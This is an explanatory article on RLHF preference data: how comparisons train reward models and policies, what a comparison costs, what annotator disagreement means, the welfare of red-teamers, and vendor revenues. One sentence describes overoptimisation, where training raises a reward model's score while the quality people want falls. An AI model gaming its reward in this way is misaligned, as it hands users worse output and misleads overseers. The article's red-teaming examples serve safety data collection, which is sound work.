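# Collecting human preferences for RLHF: what it costs, what it leaves out, and why harmful outputs cannot all be listed

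## How human comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of its responses. Someone reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which responses people would pick, then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have used it for their own models.

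RLHF exists because pre-training, the first stage of training, does not produce an assistant. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model continues harmful or biased text as readily as any other. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook that appeared in print in July 2026, gives a harmless example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, followed by the governor of Florida and a string of fragments typical of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other later training, gave the name and the dates of both terms and stopped. All training after pre-training, including RLHF, is called post-training.

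### One prompt through the pipeline

In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. The question has no correct answer, which makes the prompt a good example.

Before collecting comparisons, the developer usually fine-tunes the pre-trained model on human-written responses so that it answers prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the standard recipe, used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The developer then keeps one copy of the fine-tuned model frozen, the *reference model*, and continues training another, the *policy*. A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, so drawing from it twice for the same prompt normally gives two different responses, here poem A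 and poem B.

An annotator, a person paid to compare, rate or write responses, reads both poems and picks B. This is one *preference comparison*. The record includes the prompt, the chosen poem and the rejected poem, but not the reason for the choice. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, but developers mostly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training on it.

The comparison then goes to the *reward model*. This is typically another copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the last layer, which would have produced words, swapped for one that produces a single number. Write r(A) for the number it gives poem A. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning pairwise contests into ratings, converts two such scores into a probability:

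P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance is 1/1.37, or 73%. A lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten to both scores leaves every prediction the same, because only the difference matters. A reward of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to another reward, just as a chess rating is meaningful only relative to an opponent's.

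Suppose the reward model scored poem A one point above poem B, but the annotator picked B. The model had given that choice only a 27% probability. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's choice, which is 1.31 here and would have been 0.31 had the annotator picked A. The update raises B's score and lowers A's, and it is larger the more wrong the prediction was. Here it is scaled by 0.73, compared with 0.27 for a correct prediction made with the same confidence. Because the same parameters compute every poem's score, the update also shifts the scores of poems that no annotator has read.

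The next stage does not need an annotator. The policy writes a new poem, C, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy so that higher-scoring poems become more probable and lower-scoring ones less. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's counterpart to the OpenAI paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 written by a language model.

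### What the training maximises

The policy's training has a compact objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the policy generates for them. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's responses. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

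This objective has an exact mathematical solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. An extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A small β therefore lets the policy put nearly all its probability on whichever responses the reward model scores highest.

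The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores are good estimates only for such responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the penalty's main purpose, along with keeping responses varied. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality people want falls. It is less clear how much the penalty matters in practice. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient to 0.001 and thought the term might be wholly unnecessary.

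Rafailov and colleagues also showed that the separate reward model is optional. The reward determines the best policy, so the reward can be written in terms of that policy, as β times the logarithm of (policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), replaces the reward scores with these log-ratios and trains the policy directly on the pairs. For the goldfish prompt, it raises the probability of poem B relative to poem A, measured against the reference model, without having the model write a poem C to be scored. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO is simpler to run than PPO but needs the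 same human comparisons.

### Why people compare responses

Reinforcement learning normally starts from a written reward function, such as the score in a video game, but nobody can write a formula for a good response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough substitute tends to produce behaviour that scores well on the substitute but isn't what the person wanted.

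In the fine-tuning step, developers have people demonstrate what they want instead of comparing outputs, but this requires people who can do the task well. Lambert, in the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, treats it as a core intuition of the field that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. For example, an annotator who could not write a decent poem about a goldfish can still quickly tell which of two is worse.

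Annotators sometimes give absolute scores. But Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to provide in some domains and just as useful for learning, and Lambert reports that developers usually train on relative rankings and keep ratings as side information. Ranking several responses also produces many comparisons at once. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

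Comparisons are easy to make, but they leave out information. Lambert notes that the chosen response is only better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong. Annotators also disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while Bai and colleagues measured only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as chance, so it cannot record that two groups of people reliably want different things. A single score per response also cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. That score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste.

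### Asking for the helpful response, or the harmful one

Bai and colleagues collected separate data for two of those qualities. For *helpfulness*, annotators had open-ended conversations with a model, asked it for help with any text task they liked, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For *harmlessness*, annotators did red teaming. They tried to provoke harmful output, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and at each turn chose the *more harmful* response, so the reward model must give the higher score to the response they didn't choose. The core dataset contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Annotators were told little about how to define either word and mostly used their own sense of both.

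Annotators were asked to pick the worse response because the conversation continues from whichever response they pick, which lets a red-teamer find out how bad the model's responses can get. As a result, after the first turn the data held few examples of a good reply to someone with harmful aims. Bai and colleagues concluded that their data taught models what not to do but little about what to do instead, such as explaining why a request was harmful. They advised others to have annotators choose the better response.

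Helpfulness and harmlessness data also conflict. A reward model that Bai and colleagues trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, though training on a mixture worked for both. Ouyang and colleagues kept a single dataset and handled the conflict through their instructions, which told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A preference comparison therefore records an annotator's answer to the developer's particular question, which need not be "which is better?"

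### From video games to chat models

People had been training software agents with human ratings since at least 2008, but the modern method dates from 2017. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had contractors compare clips of Atari games and simulated robots. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to choose. Feedback on less than 1% of an agent's interactions was enough for many of the tasks, and about an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, at first for narrow tasks such as continuing a text in a given style, and later for summaries. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT, which extended the method to instructions of almost any kind with a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter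 InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A month later, Bai and colleagues published Anthropic's work on helpfulness and harmlessness, in which they also gave annotators newly trained models roughly every week. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the year and said it had trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT.

### RLHF in 2026

In early 2023, RLHF was almost a synonym for post-training. The RLHF Book now calls it "just one piece" of the process, alongside fine-tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code without any human preference. Much of the new research has gone to verifiable rewards, but they do not help with open-ended tasks such as the goldfish poem. For these tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes another option, in which a language model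 scores a response against a written list of criteria and the scores add up to a reward. The use of a language model instead of a person to label preferences, called AI feedback, goes back at least to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022).

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still calls RLHF the dominant technique for fitting a model to human goals and values. However, RLHF does not always require new human comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented post-training recipe, ends with an RLHF stage on 75,815 prompts from the dataset that Bai and colleagues released. It does not train on the annotators' choices in that dataset, and every reward comes from a reward model that was already publicly available.

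Frontier developers disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 confirms that the company engages workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but gives no quantities. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data from users, vendors, experienced professionals and other AI models, but does not mention preference comparisons. According to Lambert, nobody outside the labs knows the balance of human and AI preferences used to train the latest models.

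### What the comparisons pin down

Preference labels attach to particular responses, whether people or models supply the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, describes the reward as a hidden function that training infers from noisy comparisons. Bai and colleagues found a case where this inference failed. They tested their reward models on a question about how US presidential elections work, with two answers written by people. One admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was fluent but wrong, giving the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward models strongly preferred the wrong answer. This was the worst case in the test set, and Bai and colleagues tentatively suggest that it occurred because the training comparisons contained only responses from language models, while a person had written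 this answer.

Human comparisons cover only the responses that annotators read. The reward model extrapolates from them to score every other response, including each new one that the policy writes during training.

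## What one comparison costs

Published figures for the cost of one preference comparison range from ten cents to nearly six dollars. Most of the variation comes from how long an annotator spends on a pair and how much of the surrounding work the figure includes.

### Minutes, wages and the work around them

The first expense is the annotator's time. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only a few seconds to choose between two clips of a video game, but chat responses take longer to read. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 10 seconds to five minutes per pair for the comparisons behind its reward models. In *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on a model that answers questions by searching the web, a comparison took ten minutes on average, only a third less than the 15 minutes it took to write an answer.

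Hourly pay varies less. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which describes how Anthropic collected attacks on its models, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid annotators from the freelance platform Upwork $20 an hour. *Safe RLHF* (2023), another project on harmful text, reports average wages of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour. At $20 an hour, ten seconds of work costs six cents, two minutes cost 67 cents and ten minutes cost $3.33.

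*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare itemised account of annotation costs, although for a simpler task than comparing responses. Annotators read German TikTok comments and marked which ones were hostile to immigrants. Six people worked a total of 26 hours at £9 an hour and made 8,150 judgements on 5,000 comments, or about one every 11 seconds. Two other recruits did not get past the qualification stage. The recruitment platform charged a fee equal to a third of the annotators' pay, which brought the total to $416, or 8.3 cents per comment.

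Many developers also buy more than one vote on some or all pairs. *HRLAIF* (2024), a study of AI feedback, reports that human annotation cost ¥6.3 (about $0.88) per pair, with three annotators per pair. Each vote therefore cost about 29 cents.

Checking the work requires staff time as well as wages. The *WebGPT* team gave prospective contractors a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every annotator do the same ones, to see how often they agreed. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset project, the researchers inspected samples from each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. They did not require 100% because it was not commercially feasible for the annotation company.

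How annotators are paid also affects what a developer gets for its money. Ganguli and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for each set of five conversations. Some workers responded by reusing a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, which produced many attacks of little value. Bai and colleagues had about 30 regular annotators, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of the comparisons in a given week, partly because they opted into more work and were paid by the task, which encouraged quicker conversations.

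### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 usable comparisons of ordinary chat responses. The budget below assumes that each vote takes two minutes and that workers earn $18 an hour, which is within the range Ganguli and colleagues paid. It also assumes a platform fee of one-third, the rate Hakimi and colleagues' platform charged. The other quantities are illustrative.

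| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One vote on each of 100,000 pairs | 2 minutes at $18 an hour | $60,000 |
| Replacements for unusable work | The developer buys 125,000 pairs and discards a fifth | $15,000 |
| Repeat labels | Two more votes on one pair in ten | $15,000 |
| Quality checks | A reviewer on $36 an hour rereads one pair in ten | $15,000 |
| Platform or vendor fee | A third of everything above | $35,000 |
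| Instructions | 300 hours of staff time at $100 an hour | $30,000 |
| Paid trials | 100 candidates for three hours each | $5,400 |
| **Total** | | **$175,400** |

Each usable comparison costs $1.75, nearly three times the 60 cents an annotator earns per vote. Collecting three votes on every pair would raise the cost to $3.55.

The most important assumption is that a vote takes two minutes. If it took 30 seconds, a comparison would cost about $0.70, half of which would be the fixed cost of instructions and trials. If it took ten minutes, as in *WebGPT*, a comparison would cost $7.35. Reading time alone can therefore change the price tenfold.

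The work also takes months unless the team is large. The votes in this budget take 5,000 hours in total. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take 33 to 50 weeks.

### Why published prices differ so much

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2023 Google study, estimated that human annotation cost $0.67 per pair of short summaries. In the Interconnects newsletter post *Llama 2 follow-up*, Lambert estimated that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, its 2023 chat model. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons, which works out to nearly $6 each.

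| Source | Price | What it bought | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakimi and colleagues | $0.083 | A label on one short comment | Pay and platform fee |
| Liu and colleagues | $0.10–$0.70 | One comparison | Estimated cost of production, with some unpaid work by the researchers |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | One vote on two short summaries | A vendor's list price |
| *HRLAIF* | About $0.88 | Three votes on one pair | Human annotation |
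| Ganguli and colleagues | At least $1.54 | One red-team conversation | Pay only |
| Interconnects | Nearly $6 | One comparison, often within a longer conversation | An outsider's estimate of what Meta paid |

Liu and colleagues' price is low partly because some of the researchers annotated without pay. They also reduced the annotators' work by using language models to check many factual, mathematical and coding answers in advance. For planning, they suggest $0.50 per comparison, or $50,000 for 100,000 comparisons. That is less than a third of the budget above, which includes fees, instructions and discarded work.

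*RLAIF vs. RLHF* calculates the $0.67 from Google Cloud's list prices, which were about 11 cents per 50 words for classification tasks. A post with two summaries averaged 304 words. According to the paper, the estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and any premium for experts. At the same rate, two responses of 500 words each would cost about $2.20 before counting the prompt.

The Anthropic figure is per conversation. Ganguli and colleagues report that crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 for 38,961 red-team conversations, or $1.54 each. Most conversations had one to four turns, and the annotator made a comparison at each turn. If the average was two or three turns, each comparison cost 51 to 77 cents in pay, which also covered the time spent writing attacks. Ganguli and colleagues add that engineering, model training and computing brought the full cost to at least ten times the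 cost of the crowdworkers. That is more than $15 per conversation, though much of it went on building and running the models that annotators attacked.

This $60,000 is also the source of a per-sample cost that recurs in comparisons of human and AI feedback. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the roughly 39,000 conversations in the original paper and by the roughly 45,000 samples in the public release, which gives a range of $1.30 to $1.55, and adopts $1.30. It describes this figure as an estimate of the cost of commissioning similar data, and the figure covers only annotators' labour. Annotators earn less than this for a single choice in a longer conversation, and vendors charge more for a finished comparison.

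Confusing units can easily change a cost estimate. Lambert first estimated $20 million for Llama 2, then lowered it to $8 million after noticing a confusion between prompts and turns of conversation. There were four turns per prompt, but dividing $20 million by four would give $5 million, or about $3.60 per comparison, so the correction must have involved something else too. Still, $6 per comparison is not implausible. In the worked budget, a comparison costs that much if each vote takes about eight minutes, or fewer minutes if the vendor takes more than a third.

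### What a $500,000 contract buys

A frontier developer usually buys comparisons from a company that recruits and manages annotators. Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes a typical contract as worth about $500,000, with the data delivered in several batches. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions for the annotators, which people outside the lab rarely see. OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy.

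The developer discards much of the first batches because it is still working out what it wants, and the early results show where its instructions are unclear. If a quarter of the money goes on discarded work, the price of each remaining comparison rises by a third. At the worked budget's price of $1.75, which already allows for discards, $500,000 buys about 285,000 comparisons, compared with fewer than 90,000 at the Llama 2 price.

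*BeaverTails* gives a detailed example of this early period. The researchers and annotators at first agreed on only 60–70% of labels, so many of the early batches would have failed the 90% rule. They disagreed about whether an incorrect answer could count as harmless, and about how an assistant should discuss gun control or the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers concluded that their criteria were too simple and changed them, which raised agreement by about 15%. The vendor passed on annotators' questions almost daily for two months, and by the end agreement had reached 88–92%.

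According to Lambert, being able to pay does not guarantee access to annotators, because vendors have a limited supply and favour well-known customers with large budgets. Buyers also waste part of what they spend, because few teams have the time to make full use of human data. Many contracts restrict buyers from publishing the data, which helps explain why so few real prices are public.

### What disagreement does to the price

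Annotators who disagree give less information for the same money. Suppose that every pair has one right answer, that each annotator finds it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Bai and colleagues measured 63% agreement, which gives a p of about 75%. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 63% is not far above chance.

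Information theory measures how much a vote is worth. One bit is the information in a fully reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A vote that is right with probability p carries this many bits:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When p is 75%, that is about 0.2 bits. The table below gives the result for other levels of agreement and how often the majority of three annotators would be right.

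| Agreement between two annotators | Each is right | Bits per vote | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 0.20 | 85% |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 | 93% |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 | 96% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.70 | 99% |

Raising agreement between labellers from 63% to 73%, about the rate that Ouyang and colleagues and *WebGPT* report, nearly doubles the information in each vote. This can justify spending a good deal on screening and instructions. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, tested applicants on how well they recognised harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups.

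Labeling the same pair several times costs more per bit of information than labeling different pairs once. At 60 cents a vote and 63% agreement, a single vote costs about $3 per bit. A majority of three costs $1.80 and carries 0.39 bits, or about $4.60 per bit. The same $1.80 would buy single votes on three different pairs, which carry 0.59 bits in total. Repeat labels make more sense for a test set, where each label has to be reliable. Hakimi and colleagues collected one label for each of 3,800 training comments and three or six for each of 1,200 evaluation comments.

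The 75% may also overstate crowdworkers' accuracy. Bai and colleagues' 63% is the rate at which crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers, and the formula assumes that both groups are equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean that the crowdworkers were right only 66% of the time. Each of their votes would then provide less than 0.08 bits, and the price per bit would more than double.

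### Errors and real differences of opinion

All of this arithmetic depends on the assumption that annotators disagree because someone made a mistake. The same 63% agreement could arise without any mistakes. Suppose everyone agrees on 26% of pairs, and people's values divide them evenly on the other 74%. Two annotators would agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is 63% of all pairs. On the divided pairs, the majority of three depends only on whom the developer happened to ask. Paying for more votes would help the developer measure the division, but people would still disagree.

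Three votes per pair are not enough to tell whether annotators disagree because of error or because of different values. With 63% agreement, all three annotators agree on 44.5% of pairs in either case. To distinguish the two, a developer needs to collect at least four votes on some pairs, ask the same people again later, or look at where the disagreements occur.

Hakimi and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed on more than 90% of clear-cut comments but only 56–69% of comments on contested topics. If disagreements came only from errors made at a constant rate, agreement would be similar across topics. But contested comments might be harder to judge, so the gap alone does not prove that differences in values caused the disagreements.

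Other results from the same project suggest that much of the disagreement was error or confusion. In a first trial, annotators answered a single broad question, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance. Agreement rose considerably when annotators were asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively. An independent expert then labelled 120 comments without seeing the earlier labels, and matched the crowd's majority on 88% of them. The expert also agreed with individual annotators more than they agreed with one another, as you would expect if the annotators shared a standard but each made separate errors in applying it.

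Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern for chat responses. When people relabelled pairs without help from language models, they reproduced 81% of the original human labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. The five-point difference is small, and the 19% mismatch on objective questions is hard to attribute to values. But Liu and colleagues prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that an annotator could not decide, so their data are less informative about the cases where values matter most.

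Independence can also fail because annotators make the same mistake. If most people believe a fluent but false answer, three annotators will often agree on it, and their agreement will hide the error. Training annotators to follow the researchers' criteria, as in *BeaverTails*, also raises agreement, but that agreement measures how well annotators apply the criteria, not whether other people would accept them. Lambert lists as an open question whether disagreement in preference data is noise or signal. The evidence suggests that it is partly both, in proportions that depend on the prompts. The figure of 0.2 bits per vote is therefore best read as the information a vote provides when a right answer exists.

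### What expertise adds

For some prompts, an ordinary annotator cannot do much better than guess. Ganguli and colleagues found that crowdworkers had asked models for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and it was unclear whether they knew enough chemistry to judge how dangerous the responses were. If annotators are guessing, their votes carry no information, however many are combined. A vote from an expert who is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits.

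Expert comparisons cost more because experts earn more per hour and because difficult responses take longer to check. A ten-minute comparison costs $3.33 in pay at $20 an hour, $8.33 at $50 and $16.67 at $100, before fees, checks and discarded work. These rates are illustrative, since developers seldom publish what they pay specialists. *WebGPT*, whose contractors mostly had at least an undergraduate degree, documents the longer times.

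The best-documented open datasets do not show what one comparison costs either. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the best example of human preference data published with its collection method. Banerjee and colleagues assigned the third release, HelpSteer3, the same $1.30 per sample as Anthropic's crowdworker data. They caution that this is not what NVIDIA paid, so their figure cannot show how much skilled annotators add to the cost.

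Experts are not worth the extra cost on every task. In Hakimi and colleagues' project, the expert and the majority of ordinary annotators gave the same label 88% of the time, and 96% of the time when the annotators all agreed. For a task like that, a developer can use experts only for the pairs on which ordinary annotators disagree. This does not work for the chemistry questions, because ordinary annotators might all agree and be wrong.

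### The cost to annotators

People who label harmlessness data have to read harmful text, and red teamers have to provoke it. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teaming can cause mental health harms particular to that work, because the worker has to act as a malicious person and draw out harmful content through conversation. Content moderators, by comparison, mostly read what others have already written.

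Ganguli and colleagues consulted professionals who had worked on protecting people from harmful material, warned red-teamers about the content, and let them choose topics they could tolerate. A second group, who reviewed the finished conversations, could preview each one and skip any they did not want to read. These reviewers shared a chat channel with the researchers and earned at least $20 an hour. The professionals had recommended paying for time because quotas make reading harmful material more stressful, but most red-teamers worked through Mechanical Turk and received $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations. The researchers found that these workers could finish at least two sets an hour, and so earn at least California's $15 minimum wage.

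The reviewers reported little distress. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling afraid, compared with 1.73 for feeling attentive. Some wrote that the tasks were fun. But the survey was optional and drew only 49 responses from 15 people, all from the group with the most support. Anyone who found the work upsetting could have stopped before answering. Respondents also rated how they felt about tasks they had just completed, so the survey could not detect harm that appeared later. The researchers say that red-teamers enjoyed their work too, based on surveys and informal feedback.

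*Safe RLHF* reports eight-hour weekdays, free weekends and regular in-person meetings to reduce stress. Its wages of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour were roughly twice the local average or more, but less than half of what Anthropic paid its reviewers. Breaks, skipped conversations and support staff all raise the price of a comparison. A developer that does without them pays less, but its annotators bear more of the burden.

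## What frontier developers spend on human data

According to Hovde's policy white paper *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (2025), each of the leading AI developers was spending roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation companies by September 2025. No developer publishes how much of its budget goes to preference comparisons.

Comparisons could be a small share of the budget. Lambert's estimate of $8 million for Llama 2's comparisons would be less than 1% of a $1 billion budget. If a developer spent a tenth of that budget on comparisons at $1.75 each, it would get 57 million, about 40 times as many as Meta reported. Collecting them would take roughly 1,400 annotators working full time for a year. A large developer could arrange this, but there is no public evidence that any has.

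### Votes, demonstrations, rubrics and environments

News reports about "human data" or "data labelling" usually lump together four different purchases.

| Purchase | What a person produces | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise vote | A choice between two responses | It trains a reward model, or the policy directly |
| Written demonstration | A good response to a prompt | The policy learns to imitate it |
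| Expert scoring rubric | A list of criteria for a good response to one prompt | A language model marks new responses against the list, and the marks become the reward |
| Simulated task environment | A task, the files and software it needs, and a way to check the result | The policy attempts the task many times, and the check supplies the reward |

A developer might hire a lawyer to improve a model's work on leases. The lawyer could read two memos and pick the better one, or write a memo for the model to imitate. To write a rubric, the lawyer would list what a good memo must contain, such as the date by which the tenant has to give notice, and what should lower its score, such as an invented court case. To build an environment, the lawyer and an engineer would create a mock office with an inbox and a folder of contracts, and write a program to check whether the model had amended the right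 clause.

*Feeding the machine*, a feature on the annotation industry, calls data on which responses people prefer "a crude signal". A rubric records the reasons for a preference, which a vote leaves out, and a developer can use it to score any number of new responses to the same prompt. But the rubric applies only to that prompt, while a reward model trained on votes can score responses to any prompt.

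Environments are useful for training models to carry out long tasks. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes an example from Mercor, a San Francisco data vendor. Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks, far fewer than the tens of thousands of comparisons in a typical preference dataset, and used them to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight Chinese model. The share of tasks the model solved at the first attempt on a separate 480-task benchmark rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor sells this kind of training, so it had an interest in reporting a good result.

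### What Mercor's revenue includes

Mercor is also the vendor whose finances are best known. It hires lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to train and evaluate models. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* first reported that its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. About 91% of the half-year's revenue, or $559 million, came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

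Mercor pays much of this money to its contractors. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that the company's reported revenue is the total customers pay, before the experts' share is deducted. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds, which would be around $410 million for the half-year. (The summary wrongly describes the 70% increase as year-on-year growth.) The summary also gives Mercor's gross margin as 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

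Mercor therefore charges about 50% more than it pays its contractors. The budget for 100,000 comparisons in the previous section used a markup of only a third. A 50% markup would raise the price per comparison from $1.75 to $1.93.

*AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) gives a larger figure, reporting that Mercor said it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue. According to 茄子, this is June's revenue multiplied by 12, so Mercor took in about $167 million that month, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the half-year. As a rough check, *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If contractors receive two-thirds of revenue, customers are paying about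 $2.2 billion a year.

None of these figures separates votes from rubrics, environments or evaluations, and neither do the revenue figures for Mercor's larger rivals. According to *Feeding the machine*, Surge AI reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI $870 million. These totals show that developers buy a great deal of human work, but not how much of it is for RLHF.

### Chinese developers and OpenAI's forecast

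Forbes first published the estimate that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk dates the article to August 5, 2026. Forbes got the number from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and nobody has published the invoices behind it. The estimate averages about $83 million per developer, a twelfth of Hovde's figure for each leading lab. It excludes what the developers spend in China, and EconoTimes notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for environments.

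Other details in the newsletter allow a partial check. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers. Even if all of the half-year's revenue had come in that quarter, 2% would be only $12 million, or $49 million a year. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. Unless AfterQuery's total is far above that minimum, most of the $500 million must go to other companies. An investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors, including Surge AI and Turing, to Chinese developers' work, though the evidence varied by company.

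OpenAI's data budget is also unclear. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* reports a forecast of $500 million for acquiring training data in one year, and says OpenAI expected to spend less later. "Acquiring training data" could include licence fees to publishers as well as payments to annotators, so this figure and Hovde's $1 billion may not measure the same thing.

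Vendors expect their sales to grow. 茄子 reports that Mercor told investors its annualised revenue would reach $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. Mercor expects much of its later growth to come from customers other than foundation model developers, which it predicts will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, so its forecast does not strictly contradict OpenAI's. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes a plan to sell evaluation and post-training to ordinary companies.

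Both companies made their forecasts to investors, so OpenAI had a reason to predict falling costs and Mercor had a reason to predict rising sales. Mercor's revenue shows that developers were paying it much more in 2026 than in 2025, but that spending could fall quickly. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, writes that AI developers have occasionally cut back on data labelling, and that Scale AI missed its revenue and profit targets for one year. Some researchers think simulated environments could replace human feedback for some tasks. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs such environments, in July 2026.

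### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models in 2024. They calculated the labelling cost by adding up estimates of the revenue of major vendors, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They calculated the computing cost by adding up the reported training costs of six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

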